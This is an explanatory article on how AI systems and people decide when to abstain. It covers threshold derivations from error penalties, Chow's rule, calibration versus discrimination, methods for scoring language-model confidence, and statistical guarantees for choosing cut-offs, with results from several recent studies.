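# How AI systems decide when to abstain, and how their thresholds compare with those of clinicians and forecasters

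## What it means to abstain, and how the cost of an error sets the threshold

An AI system abstains when it withholds an answer because the answer is likely to be wrong. It gives up the chance of being right to avoid the risk of being wrong, and most of the theory of abstention concerns when that trade is worth making.

Doctors and forecasters also weigh the risk of a wrong answer against the drawbacks of giving none. Suppose someone asks whether a patient who had a heart attack last week will be back in hospital within a month. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, can reply that it does not know, which leaves the user without an answer. A doctor can decline to give a prognosis and refer the patient to a cardiologist, who may be able to answer. Passing a case to another person or system in this way is called deferral. A forecaster, who estimates the probability of future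 events, can leave the question blank. An answer of "50%" is still a forecast, because it can be scored against the outcome. How a blank affects the forecaster's score depends on the scoring rules.

### Refusals, hedges and requests for more information

Abstention here means what Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, call epistemic abstention, in which the model lacks a sufficient basis for a reliable answer, perhaps because evidence is missing or the question has a false premise. They distinguish it from safety refusal, in which the model declines for safety reasons even when it is able to comply, as when a chatbot won't explain how to make a nerve agent. The two can be worded almost identically, but no confidence threshold governs refusals, because a model could be 99% sure of a recipe for poison and still be right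 to refuse.

Other researchers use the word more broadly. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), defines abstention as any refusal to answer a query. The reasons may lie in the query, which may be ambiguous or ask for something no one could know, in the model's knowledge, or in human values, as with safety refusals. A confidence score works best for gaps in knowledge. As Wen and colleagues point out, it is harder to use one to tell whether a question has an answer, and a model can be very confident in its reply to a question that makes no sense. There is some evidence that these kinds of abstention also differ inside the models. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) compared ambiguous queries, knowledge limits and safety, and found that the directions in which internal activity shifts when a model declines are only partly shared.

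A hedged answer such as "I would guess Lisbon" is still an answer, but it leaves the decision to the reader, who can apply their own threshold. Wen and colleagues count a reply of the form "I can't answer, but I suppose it might be..." as partial abstention. The scoring scheme of Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, includes only correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and they say that evaluations should also handle hedges.

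Requests for more information are the hardest responses to classify. A doctor who wants a heart scan before giving a prognosis expects to answer once the result is in, and medicine has separate thresholds for testing and for treating. Kalai and colleagues treat asking for more context and saying "I don't know" as two ways of abstaining. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes a small model whose training rewards it both for abstaining on questions that the supplied information cannot settle and for getting the clarification that follows right. It seems fair to count a request for information as an abstention until the user replies, though unlike a plain "I don't know", it gives the user a way to get an answer.

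### Deriving the threshold

A decision to abstain depends on confidence and a threshold. Confidence is a system's or person's estimate of the probability that their answer is correct, and the threshold is the level of confidence below which they withhold it. Because confidence concerns how much the answerer knows and the threshold concerns what is at stake, either can be wrong while the other is right. A doctor who feels 90% sure but is right only 60% of the time will answer too often, even with a sensible threshold of 75%. A doctor whose 60% confidence is accurate will also answer too often if they set the threshold at 50% when a mistake would be grave.

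Raising the confidence threshold lowers coverage, the share of questions that get an answer. If more confident answers are more often correct, a higher threshold also raises accuracy on the answered questions. How high to set it depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

If a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses L points (the error penalty), someone who answers with confidence p can expect p − (1 − p)L points. Answering therefore scores better on average than abstaining when p is greater than L/(1 + L). With L = 3, the threshold is 75%. At that confidence, three right answers in every four earn 3 points, and the one wrong answer loses 3.

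Only the relative size of the points matters. Kalai and colleagues show that a scheme with no penalty for errors but 0.75 points for abstaining creates the same incentive, and they find it simpler to understand. Under that scheme, answering scores better on average only when the answer is more than 75% likely to be right. Plain accuracy gives zero for both a wrong answer and a blank, so L = 0, the threshold is 0, and every guess is worth making.

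In practice, abstaining has a cost too. A referral takes up a specialist's time, and the patient waits. If that cost is c, the expected value of answering has to exceed −c instead of 0, and the threshold falls to (L − c)/(1 + L). With L = 3 and c = 0.4, this is 2.6/4, or 65%. Once abstaining costs as much as an error, the threshold reaches zero and it is always worth answering. Because c is a net cost, it is negative if the specialist's opinion is worth more than the time it takes. With L still at 3, a c of −0.2 raises the threshold to 80%.

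| Error penalty L | Threshold if abstaining is free | Threshold if abstaining costs 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | always answer |
| 1 | 50% | 30% |
| 3 | 75% | 65% |
| 9 | 90% | 86% |

On a yes-or-no question, a threshold of 50% or lower has no effect, because the more likely answer always has a probability of at least 50%.

### Chow's rule

The general rule is much older than language models. C. K. Chow of IBM set it out in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) and traced it to a 1957 paper on machines that read printed characters. Such a machine "rejects" a pattern when it withholds its decision and sends the pattern for rescanning or manual inspection, which is called deferral in the vocabulary used for language models.

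Chow's rule looks at the most probable class for a given pattern. It accepts that class if its probability is at least 1 − t, and rejects the pattern otherwise. The number t is the largest chance of error worth accepting, and it comes from the costs of a rejection (Wr), a correct recognition (Wc) and an error (We):

t = (Wr − Wc)/(We − Wc)

*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) restates the same ratio for modern classifiers. The threshold derived above is a special case. A correct answer that earns a point has a cost of −1, so Wc = −1, Wr = c and We = L. This gives t = (1 + c)/(1 + L), so 1 − t = (L − c)/(1 + L), as before.

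If the probabilities are correct, Chow's rule rejects the fewest patterns possible for any given error rate. It still rejects some patterns that the machine would have classified correctly. One of Chow's own examples has two equally common classes whose measurements overlap in one region, where the better guess is right two times in three. A machine that never rejects gets 1/8 of all patterns wrong. Rejecting everything in the overlap prevents these errors but means rejecting 3/8 of all patterns, so the machine gives up two correct answers for each error it avoids. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the penalties for errors and for abstaining. With L = 3 and no penalty for abstaining, the threshold is 75%, so the machine should reject patterns in the overlap, where its confidence is about 67%. If each manual inspection carries a penalty of 0.4, the threshold is 65% and the machine should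 answer.

The same reasoning applies to people. Suppose two doctors are each 70% confident that the heart patient will stay out of hospital, and both value a right prognosis at 1 and a wrong one at −3. Giving a prognosis then has an expected value of −0.2. One doctor works in a city hospital with a cardiologist down the corridor, so a referral has a value close to 0. The other works in a rural clinic, where a referral means a long journey and has a value of −0.4. The hospital doctor should therefore refer, and the rural doctor should answer. Someone who counted only their referrals would think the hospital doctor was more cautious, even though both know equally much and reason equally well.

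The error penalty also varies, often from one question to the next. Kalai and colleagues contrast inventing an acronym's expansion with inventing an elevator's capacity limit. When they asked three chatbots in November 2025 what "PGGB" stands for, each invented a different expansion, which does little harm. A system with the same confidence about how many people an elevator can carry should abstain. So a difference in abstention rates between two parties, human or machine, is not evidence that either has the wrong threshold until someone has compared their error penalties.

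### Calibration and discrimination

The derivation assumes that p is a true probability, but a reported confidence may not be one. Researchers separately measure two ways in which it can be wrong.

A system is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues explain this with a weather forecaster, an analogy they take from the statistician Dawid. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time.

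Discrimination is how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A random ranking gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A system can be perfectly calibrated and still have no discrimination. Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions, gets 600 right, and reports 60% confidence every time. Its calibration is perfect because its confidence matches its accuracy, but its AUROC is 0.5. Its confidence is useless for choosing which answers to withhold, because any threshold either lets all 1,000 through or withholds them all. At L = 3, the best it can do is abstain on every question and score 0.

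Another system also gets 600 right, but it reports 95% on half of the questions and 25% on the rest, and is right that often in each half. It is no better calibrated than the system that reports 60% on every question, but its AUROC is about 0.86. With a threshold of 75%, it answers 500 questions, gets 475 right and 25 wrong, and scores 400 points. If it reported 99% and 90% instead of 95% and 25%, the ranking and the AUROC would not change, but it would answer every question and lose 600 points, because both figures are above the threshold. Raising the threshold to 95% would bring the score back to 400, whereas no change of threshold would improve the score of the system that always reports 60%.

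Real models have both faults. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained models to decide, before attempting a question, whether to solve it or hand it to a stronger system. One version of a small model chose to solve 82.4% of a set of mathematics questions and was able to solve 81.8% of the set. Those shares are nearly equal, but only 79.0% of its decisions were correct, slightly below the 81.8% it would have achieved by attempting every question.

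Calibration fails more visibly, and nearly always towards overconfidence. *Blind Spots* (2026) had models estimate their chance of success before starting tasks in a command-line terminal. On one benchmark, the best-calibrated model, GLM-5.2, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, and the worst, Qwen3.5-9B, overestimated by 38.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested how models use such estimates to make decisions. They offered models a series of nine programming contracts, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure, so that L = 1. They chose the tasks so that a model could do half of them. Accepting every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while accepting only the ones it could complete would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. The models' decisions were roughly rational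 given their own estimates, with some aversion to risk, but the estimates were too high, so the models accepted contracts they then failed. After seeing its failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 cut its acceptances to about half by the fifth contract. Its profits rose mainly because it accepted fewer contracts, although its ability to tell which tasks it could do had not improved.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found that models didn't apply the threshold that the penalty for an error implied. They told ten models, most of them from 2025, the penalty for a wrong answer, which went up to 100 points. At 100 points the threshold is 99%, so on a very hard exam a model should abstain on almost every question. The models still answered nearly all of them. When Wang and colleagues applied the L/(1 + L) rule to the models' reported confidence, all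 ten scored better on that exam at the higher penalties. The reported confidence therefore held information that the models didn't use in their decisions. It was still poor, though, because even with the rule every model's average score was below the zero it would have earned by never answering.

Chow's rule may not be the best one when the probability estimates contain errors. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed this and proposed a separate threshold for each class. But an error in an estimate does harm only when it puts the estimate on the wrong side of the threshold. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), a rejection costs a fifth as much as an error, which puts the threshold at 80%. The system should then answer whether the true probability is 88% or 96%, so mistaking one for the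 other does no harm.

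## Getting a confidence score and choosing a cut-off

Few models give a reliable confidence score with each answer. The usual remedy is to leave the model unchanged, score each answer after the model produces it, and withhold any answer that scores below a cut-off. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, call this selective answering, as opposed to training the model to abstain. Its main advantage is that an operator can change the cut-off at any time, so the same model can serve both a hospital and a quiz app.

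If the score is a calibrated confidence, the cut-off is the threshold, L/(1 + L). Many scores are not calibrated, and some are not probabilities. In either case, someone has to find the cut-off by checking the scores against labelled cases, whose right answers are already known.

### Classifiers and their class probabilities

Confidence scores are easiest to get from image classifiers and risk models, because these models give a probability to each output on a fixed list. A network might sort chest scans into "tumour" and "no tumour", for example, or predict whether a heart patient will be back in hospital within a month. The probability of the most likely output can serve as the confidence score, with no extra computation.

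Those probabilities are often too high, and the standard correction is temperature scaling. A network first gives each class a raw score, and a function called softmax turns the raw scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. Temperature scaling divides the raw scores by a constant T before that step. If there are only two classes and their raw scores differ by 4, the more likely class gets a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻⁴), or about 98%. With T = 2.5, the difference shrinks to 1.6 and the probability to 83%. Developers choose the T that best fits the probabilities to a set of labelled cases. The most likely class stays the same at any T. With only two classes, the ranking of cases also stays the same, so scaling improves calibration without changing discrimination.

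A single probability also doesn't show why the network is uncertain. A reading of 60% may mean that six in ten scans like this one turn out to be tumours, or that the network was trained on too few similar scans to give a reliable estimate. An ensemble, a set of networks trained on different samples of the data, can help distinguish the two. If every network gives 60%, the scan is probably hard to classify in itself. If half give 95% and half give 25%, the average is still 60%, but the disagreement suggests a lack of data. Ensembles are rare for language models because they require several rounds of training.

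### Token probabilities

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, rather than choosing from a fixed list, and assigns each token a probability. Multiplying these gives the probability of the exact wording, which is a poor guide to whether the answer is right. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) explains that many wordings can express the same meaning, so a model may give a fact a high probability but any one phrasing of it a low one. The product also shrinks as the answer gets longer. If every token has a probability of 95%, a two-token answer has a probability of 90% and a twenty-token answer 36%.

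Averaging over the tokens removes most of the length effect but can hide the one token that matters. If an answer has nineteen tokens at 99% and one, the date, at 30%, its average (the geometric mean) is still 93%. This may be why *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), which tested models that handle images as well as text, found that the uncertainty of the most uncertain token was a better score than the average.

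Token probabilities work best when the answer is one token long. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) showed that a model with 52 billion parameters was well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice tests, as long as it could see the options and only had to name a letter. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both its accuracy and its calibration worse. Further training on human feedback, which turns a raw model into an assistant, also seemed to badly damage calibration, but dividing the model's raw scores (logits) by a temperature of 2.5 largely restored it on three tests. Kadavath and colleagues warned that heavier training might do damage that a single temperature could not correct. Those models are now outdated, and a more practical obstacle today is that many commercial models are available only through interfaces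 that do not reveal token probabilities.

### Asking the model

The model can also judge its own answer. It first answers a question. A second prompt then contains the question and the proposed answer, and asks whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. The score, which Kadavath and colleagues named P(True), is the probability of the token for "true". This adds only one short step. Because the verdict is a single token, the wording and length of the original answer no longer distort the score directly.

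In those early tests, P(True) was poorly calibrated without worked examples in the prompt and tended to sit near 50%. Adding twenty examples from the same task fixed much of this. Showing the model five of its own attempts before asking about one of them also helped, though less for long answers such as computer programs. Models of every size were worse at judging answers from a large model than from a small one, presumably because a large model's mistakes are more plausible.

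A related score, P(IK), short for "I know", is the model's estimate, before it proposes an answer, of the probability that it knows the answer. Kadavath and colleagues had to train the model to produce this score. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right, the training data contained that question 20 times with the label "know" and 10 times with the label "don't know". They trained an extra output on the model to predict the label.

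The AUROC was 0.86 on new trivia questions and 0.93 on arithmetic, but only 0.61 on story completion and 0.62 on mathematical word problems. Adding story completion, arithmetic and programming to the trivia training raised it to 0.85 on story completion and 0.75 on the word problems, which were still not in the training data. Calibration on the word problems also improved, but the predictions went from too low to too high. So a P(IK) score needs labelled questions of the kind it will be used on.

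Judging whether to attempt a question before answering it avoids the computation of generating an answer, but is less accurate without training. Yang and colleagues compared the approaches on a small model's decisions about which mathematics problems to attempt, using a measure of decision quality on which 1 is perfect. The best untrained score based only on the question reached 0.57. Using the probability of the least probable token in a single answer gave 0.76, and using agreement among five answers gave 0.78. A version of the model trained by reinforcement learning to judge itself beforehand reached 0.80 while writing only about 151 tokens per question. However, training a model to judge itself can also change its ability to solve the problems. Fine-tuning models on bare "solve" or "delegate" labels left them with about a third of their mathematical performance on average, whereas reinforcement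 learning left it intact.

The simplest method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. This works with any model and adds only a few tokens, but it often fails because the model gives the same number every time. In *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models*, 80.7% of the readable replies gave the maximum confidence, whether or not the answer was right, and larger models did no better. Of all replies, 9.6% contained no usable number.

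Better prompts improve confidence scores. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, tested a prompt that asks for several candidate answers plus "none of the above", each with a probability. The probabilities must sum to 1, so a model cannot give 95% to Paris, London and Berlin all at once. Compared with asking for a single number, this prompt raised the average AUROC from 0.72 to 0.77 and cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 23 percentage points to 14. Reading confidence from phrases such as "I am not very sure" worked worst.

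### Agreement among repeated answers

A model that is guessing tends to give different answers each time. Language models choose tokens partly at random, so an operator can ask the same question repeatedly and measure how much the answers agree. Agreement is hard to measure because the same answer can be worded differently, as in "St. Louis" and "It was held in St. Louis, Missouri."

Semantic entropy, a measure from 2023, deals with this by grouping the answers by meaning before counting them. A second model checks every pair and puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. Suppose ten answers to the question of which city hosted the 1904 Olympics fall into a group of 6 for St. Louis, 3 for Paris and 1 for Chicago. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the entropy is

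H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats,

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. If all ten answers agreed, the entropy would be 0. If all ten differed, it would be ln 10, or 2.30.

Higher entropy means less confidence, so *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) converts it into a score that equals 1 at zero entropy and falls towards 0 as entropy grows. This keeps the ranking of the questions but does not make the score a calibrated probability. Entropy also describes the whole spread of answers rather than the one the user will see, as Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*. In the Olympic example, entropy is 0.90 whether the system replies "St. Louis" or "Chicago". Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues preferred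 to count how many of the other samples match the system's reply, which would give 5 for "St. Louis" and 0 for "Chicago".

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues' version also handles questions with several right answers. A model asked to name a European capital could give ten different correct replies, and grouping them by meaning would produce the highest possible entropy. The researchers include the question when they compare two replies, so "London" and "Paris" can count as a match.

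Sampling and comparing answers takes computing time. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that semantic entropy typically needs about ten full answers per question, and that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of answers. Checking every pair of ten answers in both directions takes 90 comparisons. Comparing only the answer being scored with the others takes far fewer. Researchers have also trained small classifiers that estimate semantic entropy from a single pass through the model.

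Sampling more answers doesn't help when a model makes the same mistake every time. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) plots the semantic entropy of answers to trivia questions from Qwen3 4B, a small model. A large share of the answers had entropy at or near zero, and these included both right and wrong ones. An entropy cut-off can't separate right answers from wrong ones when their entropy is the same.

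### Probes of hidden activations

Probes can sometimes tell those answers apart. A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that takes the model's internal activations as input and predicts whether the answer will be right. To train one, the developer needs access to the activations and a set of questions with the model's answers marked right or wrong. Once trained, the probe adds almost no computation per question. In the Qwen3 experiment, the probe gave a range of scores to answers that all had zero entropy, and it often scored the wrong ones as riskier.

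Neither method was better on every model. On trivia questions, Phillips and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.88 for semantic entropy and 0.81 for the probe with Llama 3.2 3B, but 0.84 for semantic entropy and 0.89 for the probe with Qwen3 4B. The two scores were only moderately correlated, and combining them generally beat entropy alone, with the clearest exception on a set of medical questions that were very hard for the models. All four models were small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, so the gain may not be the same size in the largest systems.

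Like P(IK), probes often fail on unfamiliar types of question. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) found a direction in a model's activations that separates right from wrong answers to science exam questions. It also worked on related school subjects, but not on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In two of the small models they examined, the directions for different types of question were almost at right angles, which would explain why a probe for one type was little use for another.

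### Which scores work best now

Wang and Zhang's June 2026 comparison is the most useful for anyone who can see only a model's output. They tested 24 methods on four models, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. The table shows averages over three sets of open-ended questions.

| Score | Times asked | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Phrases of doubt, converted to numbers | once | 0.70 |
| A single stated confidence | once | 0.72 |
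| Stated probabilities for several candidates | once | 0.77 |
| Semantic entropy | five | 0.76 |
| Agreement between the answer and the other samples | five | 0.78 |
| Stated probabilities for several candidates, averaged | five | 0.83 |

Asking the model for a probability five times and averaging the results worked better than asking once or counting how often its answers agreed. A more elaborate method, which varies how cautious the prompt tells the model to be and combines its stated confidence with the agreement between its answers, did about equally well. No method was best in every case. The small number of samples may also have lowered semantic entropy's results, since five answers allow only seven combinations of group sizes, which gives many questions the same score.

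On the trivia questions, semantic entropy ranked the two larger models' answers less well than the two smaller models' answers. For GPT-5-mini, it had an AUROC of 0.71, while asking once for stated probabilities gave 0.83. On a set of easy questions, which GPT-5-mini got right about 95% of the time, a single stated confidence was off by only 1 percentage point on average, but averaging over five attempts increased the error to 11 points, probably because a few stray answers pulled the confidence down too far.

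Operators who run the model themselves have more options. Zhang and colleagues compared average token probability, P(True), semantic entropy and a probe on three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Token probability was the worst at ranking answers. Of the answers withheld using token probability, 59% were wrong, compared with 85% using semantic entropy at the same coverage. The probe was the most consistent of the four methods, though semantic entropy beat it in some settings.

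They also found that training a model to be more accurate can make its confidence signals less reliable. After this training, token probability, P(True) and semantic entropy often ranked Llama 3.1 8B's answers noticeably less well, while a probe refitted to the new model still ranked them well. A probe is probably the best default for a team with labelled data and access to the activations, as long as they refit it whenever the model changes. Without that access, asking the model several times to state a probability looks like the better choice.

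### Choosing the cut-off on labelled cases

An operator with a good confidence score still has to choose a cut-off. Suppose the operator has 1,000 labelled questions and sorts the model's answers by score. Of the 400 highest-scoring answers, 12 are wrong, compared with 25 of the next 100.

An operator who knows the error penalty can add up the points at each cut-off. With L = 3, answering the top 400 earns 388 − 36 = 352 points. Answering the next 100 as well adds 75 points and loses 75, so it makes no difference to the total, as the 75% threshold implies.

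In practice, operators often start from a maximum error rate instead, such as "no more than 5% of our answers may be wrong". This limits the average over all the answers a system gives, whereas a threshold limits how uncertain any one of them can be. Going from 400 answers to 500 leaves the points unchanged at L = 3 but raises the error rate from 3% to 7.4%, which is over the 5% limit. An error limit can also allow answers that lose points. A system with 900 answers at 99% confidence and 100 at 60% can give them all with an error rate of 4.9%, but the last 100 lose 60 points at L = 3.

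Twelve errors in 400 is 3%, below a limit of 5%, but the true rate could be higher if the operator was lucky with this sample. A one-sided upper bound allows for that. If the true error rate were 4.8%, a sample of 400 would contain 12 errors or fewer only 5% of the time. So 4.8% is the 95% upper bound, and the cut-off passes. This is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which uses exact binomial probabilities. Hoeffding's simpler formula adds √(ln 20/(2 × 400)), or 6.1 percentage points, to the observed rate. That gives 9.1%, so the same cut-off fails. Even with no errors, the Clopper–Pearson bound requires 59 answered questions to support a limit of 5%, and 299 to support a limit of 1%.

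The bound of 4.8% is valid only if the operator chose the cut-off before looking at the labels. Suppose they instead try 20 cut-offs and, of those that pass, keep the one that lets the system answer most often. Each bound has a 5% chance of being too low, and the operator is more likely to keep a cut-off where errors look rare by luck. If the 20 tests were independent, the chance that at least one bound was too low would be 64%. The tests overlap, so the real chance is smaller, but it can be well above 5%.

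The usual correction divides the permitted risk by the number of cut-offs. With 20 cut-offs, each bound has to hold with a probability of 99.75% instead of 95%. The upper bound for 12 errors in 400 then rises to about 6.3%, so the cut-off no longer passes. To pass, it would need to have 8 errors or fewer.

Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, combine these pieces into a complete procedure. The operator fixes K cut-offs in advance, a maximum error rate α and a permitted chance of failure δ. For each cut-off, they calculate an upper bound on the error rate that holds with probability 1 − δ/K. Among the cut-offs whose bound is no higher than α, they use the one that lets the system answer the most questions. If no cut-off passes, the procedure reports that it cannot meet the target. The division by K is easy to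 omit, and Dong and Shinnou's printed algorithm omits it. The algorithm tries every score in the labelled set as a cut-off and applies the full δ to each, which their proof does not cover.

### Selective classification with guaranteed risk

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, had already offered a similar guarantee for classifiers. Their procedure, selection with guaranteed risk, avoids testing every cut-off by using a binary search:

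1. Sort the m labelled cases by confidence.
2. Place the cut-off in the middle and calculate an upper bound on the error rate among the cases above it.
3. If the bound is below the target, lower the cut-off so that the system answers more. Otherwise raise it.
4. Repeat within the remaining range, for log₂ m steps (rounded up) in total.

With 1,000 labelled cases there are 10 steps, so each bound uses δ/10 instead of δ/1,000. In the running example, with a target of 5%, the first step checks the 500 most confident answers and finds 37 errors, so it raises the cut-off. The procedure returns a cut-off and a bound. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of labelled cases, the true error rate among answered cases is no higher than that bound. The procedure works with any confidence score, and *Trading via Selective Classification* (2021) applied it to a classifier for financial trading.

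The binary search relies on a higher cut-off always giving a lower error rate, which can be false. If the 100 most confident answers include 8 errors and the next 100 include 2, raising the cut-off to keep only the first 100 increases the error rate from 5% to 8%. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues point out that the search may therefore miss its target. The bound is still valid for the cut-off the search returns, but it may be higher than the operator wanted.

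### Conformal abstention

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues avoid the problem by averaging the loss over all questions, including unanswered ones. Their method, conformal abstention, assigns a loss of 1 to a wrong answer and 0 to a correct answer or an abstention. Raising the cut-off can only turn answers into abstentions, so the average loss can never rise.

The rule itself is short. With n labelled questions, use the lowest cut-off that satisfies

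(wrong answers + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The added 1 counts the next question as a wrong answer. With n = 1,000 and α = 5%, the cut-off may let through at most 49 wrong answers. This guarantees that the next question has at most a 5% chance of getting a wrong answer. The method needs no further correction for trying many cut-offs, because raising the cut-off never increases the number of wrong answers.

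This guarantee is weaker than it may sound, in two ways. First, the 5% is a share of all questions, including unanswered ones. In the running example, answering the top 500 with 37 errors meets the target because the errors are 3.7% of the 1,000 questions, even though 7.4% of the answers are wrong. A system that answers one question in five could meet the same target with a quarter of its answers wrong. The error rate among answers matters more to someone who acts on every answer they receive.

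Second, the guarantee holds on average over all the labelled sets the operator might have drawn, so an unlucky set can produce a cut-off with a higher error rate. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also give versions that hold with high probability for the set actually drawn, but these need a larger margin. With Hoeffding's formula and δ = 5%, the limit in the example drops from 49 wrong answers to 11. They also tested tighter formulas, which need a smaller margin than Hoeffding's.

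The choice of score still determines how many questions the system can answer within the limit. In experiments with Gemini Pro, an older Google model, token probability and agreement did about equally well on short trivia answers. On a dataset with many long answers, agreement met the same limits with far fewer abstentions.

The labels also have to be right. Researchers usually mark answers automatically, and Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues checked several ways of doing so against 100 hand-marked answers from the dataset with long answers. A common measure of word overlap got 45 wrong, so a guarantee based on its labels would have been a poor guide to real errors. Asking the language model whether the two answers matched, with a suitable cut-off of its own, got 4 wrong.

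### When new cases differ from the labelled ones

Every guarantee so far assumes exchangeability, which means that the new questions resemble the labelled ones as if someone had shuffled them all together and picked some to label. The guarantees also require the model and the score to stay the same, so updating the model means calculating new bounds.

The guarantee can fail even if the model is as accurate on each kind of question as before. Suppose that 300 of the 400 answers above the cut-off were to easy questions, with 3 errors, and 100 were to hard ones, with 9 errors. The overall error rate was 3%. If hard questions later make up three quarters of the answers, the rate becomes 0.75 × 9% + 0.25 × 1% = 7%. This exceeds the earlier bound of 4.8%, which was correct for the original mix of questions. Anyone who asks only hard questions will see an error rate of 9% even while the overall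 guarantee holds.

If only the mixture has changed, an operator can correct for it by giving more weight to the labelled cases that have become more common, but this requires knowing the weights. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) studied operators who want to promise both a maximum error rate and a minimum coverage. It included minimum coverage because a rule can meet the error limit by answering almost nothing. Across 1,024 simulated settings, a simple plug-in method violated these limits to a statistically significant degree in 662, and a weighted form of conformal prediction did so in 40. The paper's own procedure never violated them. With the exact weights, it certified a cut-off in 583 settings. When it had to estimate the weights from data, as any real operator would, it did so in only 8.

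They also tried a real change of source, using labelled questions about Wikipedia articles to set a cut-off for questions about news stories, but the procedure could not certify any cut-off. Labelling a few hundred of the new questions is often more practical, because the operator can then calculate a new bound without estimating how the old cases differ from the new ones.

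## What makes a language model decline when no threshold is given

Most chatbot users never state a threshold, and no operator withholds low-scoring answers for them, yet the model still declines some questions. It may decline when its confidence is low, much as if it had its own threshold, or it may have learned in training to decline in response to certain wordings. There is good evidence for both explanations.

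### GPT-4o with and without a way out

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, is the most thorough test of the first explanation. The researchers used SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions with one correct answer each, and made it multiple-choice by adding three wrong options to each question. Some options were more plausible than others. For a question about the winner of a 2010 engineering award, one option was "Golden Gate". The models dated from 2024 and 2025, and most of the analysis concerns GPT-4o. The models had to reply with a single digit, so they could not write out any reasoning.

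In the first of the experiment's four phases, the models had to answer every question, and GPT-4o got 63.7% of 1,000 questions right. Kumaran and colleagues used the probability GPT-4o gave to its chosen option as its confidence, after correcting that probability by temperature scaling on a separate set of questions.

In the second phase, GPT-4o received the same questions with a fifth option for abstaining. It abstained on 56.6%, answered 30.0% correctly and got 13.4% wrong, so its accuracy on the questions it answered was 69.1%.

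GPT-4o's confidence in the first phase predicted which questions it would decline in the second. An extra 10 percentage points of confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points. Kumaran and colleagues also tested other explanations, such as a question's difficulty, its topic and how closely Wikipedia's articles matched it. Confidence had about ten times the effect of any of these.

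The fitted curve gives a 50% chance of abstaining at a confidence of about 77%, which Kumaran and colleagues call the indifference point. The chance falls gradually as confidence rises, from about 73% at 57% confidence to about 27% at 97% confidence.

### Is 77% a threshold?

It is doubtful that 77% was GPT-4o's threshold, because the prompt gave the model a reason to lower its confidence. Kumaran and colleagues told the models to be very careful because some questions might have no correct answer among the options, and added, "It's better to be safe than sorry." In fact, every question had a correct answer. If a model expects a quarter of the questions to have no correct option, a confidence of 77% in the first phase becomes about 58% in the second. Under the formula L/(1 + L), where L is the error penalty, a threshold of 77% implies a penalty of about 3.3, while a threshold of 58% implies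 a penalty of only 1.4.

The same prompt also affected models very differently. In the table, accuracy on answered questions is calculated from the shares of right and wrong answers in the second phase.

| Model | Accuracy when forced to answer | Abstained | Accuracy on answered questions | Indifference point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 68% | 82% | 77% | 74% |
| GPT-4o | 64% | 57% | 69% | 77% |
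| Qwen3-Next 80B | 66% | 44% | 71% | 68% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55% | 27% | 57% | 38% |

Llama 3.1 70B abstained on only 4% of the questions, too few for Kumaran and colleagues to include it in their analysis. The prompt included no penalty for errors, and the differences in how often models abstained presumably come from how each developer trained its model.

GPT-4o's answers were also not accurate enough for a threshold of 77%. A calibrated system that answers only when it is more than 77% confident gets more than 77% of its answers right, but GPT-4o got only 69.1% of its answers right. With an error penalty of 3.3, it would have lost about 15 points per 100 questions, compared with a score of zero for never answering.

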